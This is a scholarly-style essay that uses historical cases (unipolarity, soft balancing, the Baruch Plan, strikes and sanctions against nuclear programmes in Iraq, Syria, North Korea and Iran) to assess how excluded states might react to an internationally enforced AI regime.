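A leading power may avoid a hostile coalition and still have to fight. Monteiro's claim that a world with one great power produces frequent wars rests partly on a count of interstate wars since 1816. His basic unit is the great-power year, so a calendar year with seven great powers counts as seven. The last row of the table shows his figures recalculated by calendar year.

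| | Multipolarity, 1816–1945 | Bipolarity, 1946–1989 | Unipolarity, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 130 | 44 | 22 |
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Great-power years at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
| Wars involving great powers | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per great-power year | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.182 |
| Wars per calendar year | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

Monteiro describes 4.2, 3.4 and 18.2 per cent as the probability that a war involving a great power would break out in a given year, but these are rates for each great power. Before 1946 there were on average about six great powers, and any of them could start or join a war. A new war involving a great power began about every four years under multipolarity, every fifteen under bipolarity and every five and a half under unipolarity. The multipolar period was thus the most warlike, although the United States spent far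 more of its time at war after 1990 than the average great power had before.

Both methods count the Kosovo war and the First World War as one war each. Monteiro anticipated Wohlforth's point that recent wars killed fewer people. He argued that it is hard to know how much unipolarity contributed to this, since the United States had also built a military that relied heavily on technology to keep casualties down.

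Twenty-two years are too few to settle the question, and Monteiro himself considers the period too short to test his theory. If wars break out at random at a constant rate, four wars in 22 years are consistent with anything from one every twenty years to one every two years, at the 95 per cent confidence level. That range includes the rates for both earlier periods. As Wohlforth objected, the 59 per cent of years at war mostly reflects Afghanistan and Iraq. Eleven of the thirteen years at war were consecutive, starting with the invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. Without those two wars, the United States would have been at war in two of the 22 years, or 9 per cent.

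An excluded state may learn more from who the targets were than from the rate. The four wars were against Iraq (twice), Serbia and Afghanistan. None of these states had nuclear weapons, and no great power fought on their side. An AI-enforced regime would probably also use force mainly against outsiders that could not retaliate, however it treated China or Russia. Monteiro's data contain no real precedent for case B. The two leading states of the bipolar period fought few wars, but they were deterring each other, whereas in case B the United States and China would be enforcing the same rules.

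### Whether anyone balanced against the United States

Scholars agree that the other great powers formed no military alliance against the United States in the fifteen years after the Cold War, but disagree about whether those powers resisted it by other means. Robert Pape argued in *Soft Balancing against the United States* (2005) that the Bush administration's doctrine of preventive war had driven other states to this kind of resistance, which he called soft balancing. Turkey, for example, refused to let American ground troops attack Iraq from its territory in 2003, and France, Germany and Russia opposed the invasion at the UN. Pape thought that continued American aggression could turn this resistance into military balancing.

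In *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005), T.V. Paul expected states to choose soft balancing when the leader's conduct worried them but did not yet threaten their sovereignty, when the leader supplied public goods that nobody else could, and when it could not easily retaliate. An AI-enforced regime would meet the first condition only while it used its tools sparingly. A remote attack on a country's computers would threaten its sovereignty directly, and might push it towards covert projects or rearmament.

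Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth replied in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (2005) that these governments had ordinary reasons for their actions. They proposed asking whether a state was responding to American power itself, or would have acted similarly if the United States had been weaker. They tested four rival explanations: profit, regional security, disagreement over a particular policy, and domestic politics. The table gives an example of each from their debate and adds an equivalent for AI. The last column extends their approach by listing what might count as evidence of balancing.

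| Ordinary motive | Example from the American case | Equivalent under an AI-enforced regime | Evidence of balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Russia sells weapons to China to keep its arms factories working | A state subsidises chip factories to create jobs and exports | It keeps paying after members offer it cheaper chips |
| Regional security | European governments plan a joint force for crises such as those in the Balkans | India builds military AI because it fears Pakistan | It designs the systems to withstand the members' attacks |
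| Policy dispute | France opposes the invasion of Iraq | A government contests one protective action at the UN | It obstructs the members on unrelated questions too |
| Domestic politics | Gerhard Schröder campaigns against the Iraq war in Germany's 2002 election | A leader denounces foreign inspectors before an election | The policy survives a change of government |

Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander raised a similar objection in *Waiting for Balancing* (2005). They looked for the usual signs of balancing, such as military build-ups and new alliances, and found little of either among most major powers. As Kaufman and colleagues quote them, the behaviour that others called soft balancing was "identical to traditional diplomatic friction". Allies quarrelled with Washington throughout the Cold War, and no one suggested that they were trying to offset American power. If every quarrel counts as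 balancing, no evidence could show that balancing had not occurred.

Critics of the claim that other states were balancing against the United States had the stronger case. In 1999 the French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, said that French foreign policy aimed at a world "composed of several poles, not just one", but French aircraft joined American ones in bombing Serbia that year. States that feared American domination would hardly have helped the United States use its power. Opposition at the UN did not stop the invasion of Iraq, though Turkey's refusal to let American troops invade from its territory deprived them of a northern front.

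Obstruction could harm an AI regime more than it harmed the United States in 2003. The American army could reach Iraq through Kuwait, but a regime that depended on one country's chipmaking machines, or on access to data centres in dozens of countries, might have no other route. Tests for balancing would also work less well. Budgets and troop movements are hard to hide, but a government can describe an AI laboratory as a medical project and nobody may find out for years. The regime's members would then be tempted to interpret ordinary industrial policy as balancing. Mistaking a commercial chip factory for a hostile one would be more dangerous for them than for academics, because they could act on the mistake.

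### A sea power or a land power

Like a leading sea power, an AI-enforced regime would act from a distance, hold no foreign territory and offer some benefits that everyone shares. Levy and Thompson point out that leading sea powers also created international regimes, partly to protect their own position. If members obeyed MIRI's ban on using protective actions for territorial gain or regime change, the regime would avoid the conduct that made land powers so frightening.

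The similarity is weaker on sovereignty. A navy could blockade a port, but it could not decide which factories a country ran inland. An AI regime would claim the right to make that kind of decision about data centres, and in case A it would exclude some countries from what might become the main source of wealth. Governments might treat this as a trade dispute if they thought the regime could do nothing else. If its tools could also shut down air defences or help overthrow a government, they would threaten what states protect most fiercely, and Europe's record of coalitions would be the better guide.

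Technology has changed how much protection distance provides in the past. Kaufman and colleagues found no consistent effect of geography in their cases. The Aegean obstructed Persia's invasions of Greece, while Rome used the whole Mediterranean as a supply route.

Britain's use of its navy shows that the reaction to a sea power can depend heavily on its methods. In the first half of the nineteenth century, Britain tried to stop the Atlantic slave trade through treaties that let its warships search foreign vessels. France declined to ratify such a treaty in 1842, and the United States refused a mutual right of search until 1862, but neither formed an alliance against Britain over the issue. Brazil, which was much weaker, banned the trade after British warships seized slave ships in its waters and harbours in 1850. Britain justified the prohibition on moral grounds and enforced it against some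 states that had not consented, yet the stronger outsiders mostly protected their own ships and did not come to Brazil's aid.

Britain provoked a worse reaction in 1807. Fearing that Napoleon would take over neutral Denmark's fleet, it bombarded Copenhagen and carried the ships away. Denmark, which had tried to stay out of the war, then allied with Napoleon and remained at war with Britain until 1814. A protective action against a neutral state's chips could likewise achieve its purpose but turn that state into an enemy.

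Even a regime that behaved like a sea power would probably face resistance from China in case A. Levy and Thompson argue that sea powers threaten one another more than they threaten land powers. England and the Netherlands, for example, fought three naval wars between 1652 and 1674. China is the only outsider that could hope to lead in AI, so its position would be closer to that of a rival sea power than a continental state that mainly wanted protection from its neighbours. The maritime record is more encouraging for the founders in the case of countries such as India and Vietnam, which might value the founders' help against China.

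The great powers Levy and Thompson studied often sided with the leading sea power because they feared the leading land power. Case B would remove that reason for joining, because the strongest naval power and Asia's strongest land power would enforce the rules together. The regime would have to win over countries such as India mainly with the benefits it offered.

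## The Soviet response to the American nuclear monopoly

From August 1945 to August 1949 only the United States had the atomic bomb, whereas leading sea powers had the same kinds of weapons as their rivals in greater numbers. In 1946 the United States proposed an international body to control the technology everywhere. The Soviet Union therefore faced both a monopoly and a proposed regime, as a great power outside an AI-enforced regime might.

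Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, drew lessons for AI from the episode but warned that it is a single observation. One shock might have changed the outcome, for example if Stalin had died in 1945, so the governments' reasoning is better evidence than the result.

### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the American plan on 14 June 1946. In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Ownership would simplify inspection, because the mere existence of a dangerous plant in other hands would be a violation. The authority alone could research atomic explosives, because Baruch thought only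 the best-informed body could recognise illicit work. A regime that kept the strongest AI models for its own use could offer the same justification.

Baruch wanted violators to face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" that no great power could veto. He argued that there would be no time for debate, because a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its know-how only once the controls and penalties were working.

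The order of the steps favoured the Americans. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the first step was a survey of Soviet resources with no comparable disclosure by the United States, which could then take the information and abandon the process. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, objected that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium and American ignorance of its scientific progress, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

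One part of the plan did address a collapse of the system by spreading the authority's plants around the world, so that no state would be left with all of them. Baruch took this idea from an earlier State Department report. A plant on Soviet soil would have kept its value even if the Americans broke their word, unlike most of the benefits in current AI proposals, but the Soviets would have had to open their territory first.

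### The Soviet counter-proposal and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing a treaty to ban atomic weapons. Its parties would destroy their bombs within three months of its taking effect and punish violations under their own laws. The great powers would keep their vetoes. Measures to ensure compliance would come only after the ban, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *international control*. The United States would thus have given up its arsenal while the Soviet Union could have continued its bomb programme in secret. Each government wanted the other to make an irreversible concession first.

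On 30 December 1946, the commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). By then Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could make day-to-day decisions by majority, but he still refused to give up the veto over punishment. Wallace thought the veto hardly mattered, because if one state broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they chose, even by declaring war. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it.

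Nine days after Britain voted for the report, a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. The US Congress had cut off most atomic cooperation with Britain the previous summer, and the ministers did not want to depend on Washington. Even a close ally that supported international control responded to exclusion by arming itself, though it remained on the American side. Governments that sign an AI treaty might likewise keep an AI project of their own in reserve.

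### What Moscow said in public and in private

The UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) records Gromyko's objections to the American proposals, which he presented to the Council that February. He said that the proposals aimed at a monopoly for one country, which was an illusion because no country could keep one indefinitely. He also said that they put off a ban until the world had worked out an elaborate control system, while the United States went on making bombs and using them for "political pressure" on other countries. In his view, abolishing the veto over punishment assumed from the start that the great powers would be the violators. China could make most of these complaints about case A.

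Cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, have come out of the Russian archives. In October 1946 a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation warned that the delegation seemed to oppose verification altogether, which weakened its position. Molotov proposed adding international inspection to the Soviet programme, and Stalin approved this in November. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* cautions that Stalin and Molotov's attention to inspection does not mean they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin was already building a bomb, and he wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from theirs. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

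The Americans were hardly more committed. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 Truman's administration had lost whatever hope it had in the talks and continued them for propaganda. They doubt that better diplomacy would have succeeded, because any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked like a threat to the Soviet Union's survival, since they would have shown the United States which atomic plants to target.

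### Four years of catching up

Stalin acted before the negotiations began. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) put all work on atomic energy under a special committee chaired by Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police. According to a history of the programme published by the Wilson Center, the committee had practically unlimited authority. Zaidi and Dafoe cite one historian's estimate that the project cost more in absolute terms than the American one, although the war had devastated the Soviet economy.

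Espionage probably saved the Soviet Union two or three years in building a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who had worked on the American bomb, gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium design, and the U.S. Department of Energy calls his information a key factor in Soviet progress. On 21 June 1946, two days after Gromyko proposed a ban on atomic weapons, the USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* set out work on two bombs modelled on the American designs. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without stolen information, so the American monopoly would have ended soon anyway.

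The table lists Soviet actions alongside the size of the American arsenal. The arsenal estimates for early 1946 and 1949 come from Zaidi and Dafoe, and those for 1947 and 1948 from David Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983).

| Date | American bombs | Soviet actions |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1946 | About 7 | The crash programme is under way |
| Mid-1947 | 13 | In August the air force displays heavy bombers copied from the American B-29 |
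| Mid-1948 | About 50 | In June engineers start the first plutonium-production reactor, and the army blockades Berlin |
| 1949 | More than 100 | Stalin lifts the blockade in May, and scientists test a bomb on 29 August |

Until the Soviet Union had its own bomb, Stalin relied on his army. He cut it from over 11 million men in 1945 to under 3 million by 1948, which suggests that he did not expect an early war. But the United States had demobilised even faster, and Western planners estimated that the Soviet Union had some 175 divisions. Although many of these were well below full strength, the planners believed they could overrun most of Western Europe, and this threat gave the United States a reason for restraint.

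The Berlin blockade tested how far the monopoly would restrain Stalin. In June 1948, after the Western powers introduced a new currency in their parts of Germany, Soviet forces cut road, rail and canal access to West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. He supplied the city by air, and Stalin could have ordered his fighters to shoot down the transport planes but let them through. Stalin lifted the blockade after eleven months. The monopoly did not stop him from starting the crisis, though it may have helped keep him from escalating it.

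Holloway similarly thought that, over the whole period, the American bomb made Stalin more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, because he feared looking weak. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, had found by late 1945 that the bomb did not help him in negotiations, and Zaidi and Dafoe say this persuaded him to try cooperation.

It is harder to judge how much of the Soviet effort was a response to the monopoly. Soviet physicists had begun a small project during the war, and the two governments were already quarrelling over Poland and Germany, so the Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb in any case. After Hiroshima, the Soviet government made the project an urgent national priority, and the offer of international control did not slow it.

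### Why the United States did not attack first

Some prominent people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy an unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in London that the West should threaten to destroy Soviet cities unless the Soviets left Berlin and eastern Germany.

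The American arsenal could not have done what they wanted. Rosenberg found that in 1948 none of the bombs was assembled, that assembling one took 39 men more than two days, and that only about thirty aircraft could drop them. Secrecy hid these limits even from the people in charge. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a January 1946 war plan that assumed 196 bombs when the United States had about seven, and say that Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were.

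By May 1949 the Air Force planned to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. A military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that even if every bomb hit its target, the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee did not expect the attack by itself to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe and the Middle East. If the United States had attacked to preserve its monopoly, it could therefore have lost the allies it was trying to protect.

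American officials also thought they had plenty of time. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science, had predicted in 1944 that others could catch up within four years, but Groves believed that Soviet industry was too backward and its uranium too poor. He overlooked the mines of East Germany and Czechoslovakia, which the Soviets worked intensively. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested one the following month, and American aircraft detected the test by collecting radioactive dust. The models of preventive war would predict little urgency in a government that expected its advantage to last.

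Moral objections also helped restrain the United States. In 1948 Truman told his advisers that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon because it killed women, children and unarmed people. The question of a preventive attack became more pressing after the Soviet test, when the United States could see that it was losing its advantage. NSC-68, a secret strategy paper of April 1950, rejected such an attack partly because many Americans would find it repugnant and partly because it would probably not defeat the Soviet Union.

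In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly recommended starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The administration disowned his speech, and the Air Force suspended the head of its war college for similar remarks. Truman then told the country that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators". Marc Trachtenberg showed in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that officials continued to discuss the idea in private, where they took it more seriously. Since the military and moral arguments both weighed against an attack, we cannot tell from this case whether moral objections alone would have stopped Truman from ordering one that he expected to succeed.

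### What AI enforcement would change

Every year brought the Soviet Union closer to a bomb, so it could avoid war and wait. In case A, China could not count on its position improving with time, so Soviet patience is a poor guide to how patient China would be. Cases B and C, which include a freeze, are closer to the Soviet situation in the 1940s.

The most obvious change is better intelligence. The Soviet programme needed mines, reactors and closed towns, which AI-assisted surveillance would probably have found years before the test. A small AI project might still escape detection, and a finished model emits nothing like the radioactive dust that revealed the Soviet bomb. The Soviets also knew far more about the American project than the Americans knew about the Soviet one. An excluded state's spies might likewise steal a model or learn which networks the regime planned to attack, however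 good the regime's own surveillance was.

A regime would also not be short of weapons. It could copy its software without limit and attack many data centres on the same day, at least the first time it used a method. Because a remote shutdown need not kill anyone, the argument that weighed on Truman would be much weaker. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, see no reason to expect whoever develops transformative AI to show the restraint that the United States showed with the bomb.

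AI enforcement might not change the position of a state with a strong army. If its data centres were disabled, China could still blockade or invade Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips, much as Soviet divisions threatened Western Europe during the American monopoly. China also has nuclear weapons, which Stalin lacked until 1949, so it could wait longer before responding than he did, unless it thought AI would make them useless. Small excluded states have no such counterweight and are closer to the weaker states whose nuclear programmes later came under attack.

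Catching up might also bring less security than it brought Stalin. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state can retaliate after any attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI capability adds little. A state with a model two years behind the regime's might therefore still be unprotected.

Inspection would probably remain an obstacle. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that great powers have never accepted monitoring as intrusive as what smaller countries undergo for their nuclear industries. They expect monitoring to be harder for AI where it overlaps with cyberweapons, which lose their value once others know about them. They suggest that an international monopoly like the one Baruch proposed would need less intrusive monitoring, though states would give up some sovereignty. But Stalin rejected Baruch's plan too, and a state that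 declined to join would still have to trust whoever controlled the monopoly.

The MIRI treaty in case B would remove one of the Baruch Plan's main defects for the United States and China, because they would stop together instead of one disarming last. Other countries would still have to admit inspectors while the two powers kept their existing models and most of the world's chips. France and India could complain, as Gromyko did, that the rules protected someone else's lead.

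## Strikes, sanctions and assurances against nuclear programmes

The Soviet Union had the strongest army in Europe to protect it while it built its first bomb. Most countries that later sought nuclear weapons had no such protection, and stronger powers bombed, sabotaged or sanctioned many of their programmes. Since 1970 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has allowed five members to keep nuclear weapons. The others promise never to acquire them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN body, check that they comply.

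Efforts to stop nuclear programmes provide the fullest record of how weaker states react when stronger ones enforce a ban on a dangerous technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives no state the right to bomb a nuclear plant, which is an important difference from an AI-enforced regime. Governments that have bombed plants acted on their own authority, and Israel, which has done so repeatedly, never signed the treaty. MIRI's draft AI treaty would give any party the right to strike as a last resort.

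### When governments attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that governments were more likely to attack, and accepted serious consequences for doing so, when they believed the other state might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. They also found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not hold attackers back, contrary to what earlier scholars had argued.

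Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* traces this sense of threat to past violent conflict with the target and to the target's authoritarian rule. When he wrote, every strike on a state without nuclear weapons had hit a non-democracy, although Australia, Britain, France and India had all considered or built a bomb. Israel bombed Iraq, which had fought it in 1948 and 1973. It did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, partly because Israel and Algeria had never fought a major war.

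FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, reports that other researchers reran the 2010 analysis with its original data and code and got the same result for violent conflict. The estimated effect is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain but its size is not. Rerunning the code also does not test whether the scholars correctly identified which governments had "seriously considered" an attack.

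In Fuhrmann's own survey of cases, the expected consequences of an attack matter more than they do in the statistics. The United States decided against bombing Chinese plants in the 1960s and North Korean ones in 1994, partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. India dropped a plan to destroy Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s partly because it feared international condemnation. In 2007 George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb a Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback", although he thought the mission would be easy. Perhaps the threat determines which programmes governments consider attacking, and they then abandon many of the plans because of the expected consequences. An AI-enforced regime that could disable computers remotely would face less severe consequences, so it might carry out many plans that past governments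 abandoned.

The same two scholars examined what 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 achieved. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks did worse, because the attackers missed their targets or did not know where the important sites were. In 1991, for example, American bombers missed many of their targets in Iraq and left some plants untouched because the Americans did not know about them.

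The peacetime strikes that worked came well before the target was close to having a bomb, when an attack is hardest to justify under international law. MIRI's Article XII allows action against a state that is about to start work on superintelligence, so it would permit strikes at the stage when they are most likely to succeed but hardest for outsiders to accept.

### Threats that work before a programme starts

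Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions look ineffective at stopping nuclear programmes because observers see only the countries that defied them. He used a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, new data on American sanctions, and detailed studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

Before the late 1970s, governments had little reason to expect punishment for seeking nuclear weapons. Congress then passed laws requiring penalties, and the United States began to impose them regularly. Miller found that sanctions did not stop programmes that were already running, but that the threat of them deterred countries that depended on American trade or protection from starting new ones. Only isolated governments with little to lose went ahead, and sanctions failed against them.

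South Korea, which relied on American troops, tried in the 1970s to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. It cancelled the purchase in 1976 after the United States threatened to withhold loans and reconsider the alliance. Taiwan gave up similar work under American pressure, later resumed it in secret, and stopped for good in 1988 after one of its scientists defected with evidence of the programme.

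In his dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller concludes that the threat of sanctions can stop a running programme only if the threat is credible and the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the likelihood of sanctions. In Pakistan, one of his case studies, the threat lost credibility. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment work, then restored it because it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. When Washington cut aid again in 1990, Pakistan could already build a bomb.

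This exception could matter a great deal for AI, because many countries already have firms or laboratories that train large models, and few of their governments expected a ban. These countries would be closer to Taiwan in the 1970s than to North Korea. Most of them depend on the United States, China or both, so in cases B and C the threat of sanctions might work even though it came late. In case A it would work against a Gulf monarchy but not against China. The regime's members would also be tempted to excuse a useful partner, as happened with Pakistan, whenever they needed its help with something else.

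### Iraq after the Osirak strike

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied and the IAEA inspected. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The UN Security Council condemned it, but Israel suffered no lasting penalty. Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, said he had stopped Saddam Hussein from making several bombs. Ehud Barak, a later prime minister, said the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by up to 15 years.

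*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011) uses new Iraqi sources to show that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme when Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. The attack prompted Saddam to start one in secret. Without the reactor, his scientists had to take a slower and more difficult route and wasted much effort, but a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The American Duelfer Report (2004), in a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), also argues that losing the reactor and failing to replace it pushed Iraq into clandestine enrichment.

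Iraq stayed in the NPT, continued to admit inspectors to its declared sites and hid the others. The same approach would suit an excluded state in case A. Iraq had little reason to stop, because nobody was threatening it with further penalties for a programme that nobody had found. The programme ended only after Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the 1991 war, when inspectors with extraordinary powers found and destroyed what the bombers had missed.

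In 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to hide the evidence from the IAEA, and is not known to have built another reactor. Israel did not admit to the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to avoid retaliating. Syria fell into civil war in 2011, so nobody can say whether he would otherwise have tried to rebuild.

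Fuhrmann points out that Iraq and Syria each had one main facility, which made the strikes much easier. Few AI programmes would depend on a single building, since a state can rent computing or spread it across sites. The two cases also suggest that an AI regime would probably do less damage to its own monitoring if it never attacked a cluster it could inspect. Syria was hiding its reactor, so destroying it did not harm the inspection regime. Iraq's Osirak reactor was open to inspectors, and its destruction led Iraq to hide its next project from them.

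### North Korea's route out of the treaty

In the early 1990s IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea responded in March 1993 by giving the three months' notice required to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it took effect. William Perry, the US defence secretary, later said that the United States had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop the programme. But the North Korean army could have shelled Seoul from its own side of the border, and the United States and North Korea settled instead. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil, two power reactors and better relations.

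The freeze lasted eight years. Miller's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS, describes its collapse. The United States repeatedly delayed the promised benefits, including sanctions relief. North Korea then violated the spirit of the deal by starting a secret enrichment programme, and the United States abandoned the deal while preparing to invade Iraq. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, having already served all but one day of its notice. It tested its first bomb in October 2006.

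North Korea was by then one of the most isolated countries in the world. New sanctions could hurt it, but China, its most important trading partner, feared a neighbour's collapse even more than it disliked the bomb. Monteiro's argument about weak states without a protector explains why the government wanted the bomb. North Korea's artillery and China's tolerance help to explain why it could get one when Iraq could not. Without a comparable way to retaliate, a small holdout in case C would be in a weaker position than North Korea was, especially if China were one of the enforcers.

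MIRI's withdrawal rule addresses part of this problem by requiring a departing state to surrender its clusters or make them unusable during its twelve-month notice period. North Korea kept its reactor, used fuel and scientists when it withdrew. But a government willing to break its word about plutonium would probably not hand over its chips either, and the regime would have to decide before the notice period ended whether to take them by force.

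### Iran before and after the June 2025 strikes

Iran has faced nearly every form of enforcement short of occupation. In 2015 it accepted limits on uranium enrichment and close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. Three years later Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement and restored American sanctions, although, according to CNAS, the evidence showed that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. PBS reports that by June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade and enough for up to ten bombs. ThePrint's *60% uranium enrichment* reports that the stock had grown by more than half since February.

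On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which the agency planned to inspect the next day. Israel began bombing on 13 June, and the United States joined the campaign, which lasted 12 days. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that the attackers hit, but that its exact location and condition remain unknown.

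The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. An early American intelligence assessment, reported by RTÉ, estimated that they had delayed Iran's programme by only a few months, while Trump insisted that the sites were completely destroyed. Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November 2025 (IAEA, 2025), but Iran kept them out of the bombed ones. Speaking for Iran, Najafi (2025) told the agency's board that the attacks were to blame.

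The United States and Israel attacked Iran again at the end of February 2026. Piotrowski (2026), in *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium*, notes that before this campaign American intelligence believed Iran had decided not to resume work on a weapon. The attackers said destroying the nuclear programme was one of their main aims, but according to Reuters (2026), the IAEA's reports in June differed very little from those written just before the war.

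Iran and the United States signed a memorandum that month. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that, under the terms American officials read to journalists, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. This exposed Iran to the commitment problem, because a president can end a waiver in a day and Iran no longer had the plants to enrich the uranium again quickly. By 8 July, American forces had struck more than 80 targets after what they called Iranian attacks on shipping, Iran had retaliated against bases in Bahrain and Kuwait, and Trump had said he thought the memorandum was "over". Xinhua's *Iran could pull out of NPT, change nuclear doctrine if U.S. attacks* (2026) quotes an Iranian lawmaker who said parliament was ready to discuss leaving the treaty.

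In the autumn, Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station and that the highly enriched uranium was still unaccounted for. On 23 November the chairman of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said that members were ready to pass a withdrawal law urgently, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026).

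Bombing disabled Iran's enrichment plants within days, which years of sanctions had failed to do, but the enforcers lost track of the most dangerous uranium. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, told Axios (*What to know about Iran's uranium stockpiles*, 2026) that the strikes could have made the threat worse than it would have been with full IAEA access. The missing uranium could be enough for several weapons, although nobody has shown that Iran is building one, and it would struggle to replace the uranium it has without working plants.

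Iran was still a member of the treaty seventeen months after the first strikes, even though its oil exports were already under sanctions and staying in had not protected it from attack. Leaving would give its enemies a reason to attack again, and as long as it can still leave, it can ask for something in exchange for staying. An excluded state under an AI regime might use a threat to expel inspectors in the same way.

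MIRI calls North Korea and Iran good historical examples of how countries can deal with a state that seeks dangerous technology in defiance of worldwide norms, though it adds that the situation with AI differs in some ways. North Korea has nuclear weapons, and inspectors cannot find Iran's uranium. These results are acceptable if the aim is to make defiance expensive and slow, but poor for a regime whose founders believe that a single successful project could kill everyone.

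### What the enforcers promised

A threat deters a state only if the state expects to escape punishment by complying. Miller thinks the United States has undermined that expectation. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after 1991, but the sanctions stayed, and in 2003 the United States overthrew Saddam largely because it wrongly believed the programmes were still active. Miller quotes Richard Nephew, an American sanctions expert, on governments that find there is "almost nothing that they can do" to satisfy those imposing the sanctions. Such governments have little reason to change their behaviour, however much the sanctions hurt.

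Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. In return, Article IV recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology and commits suppliers to help them, while Article VI commits all members, including the five nuclear powers, to negotiate on disarmament. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have cut their arsenals since the Cold War, but China has enlarged its own, and none of the five has given up its weapons.

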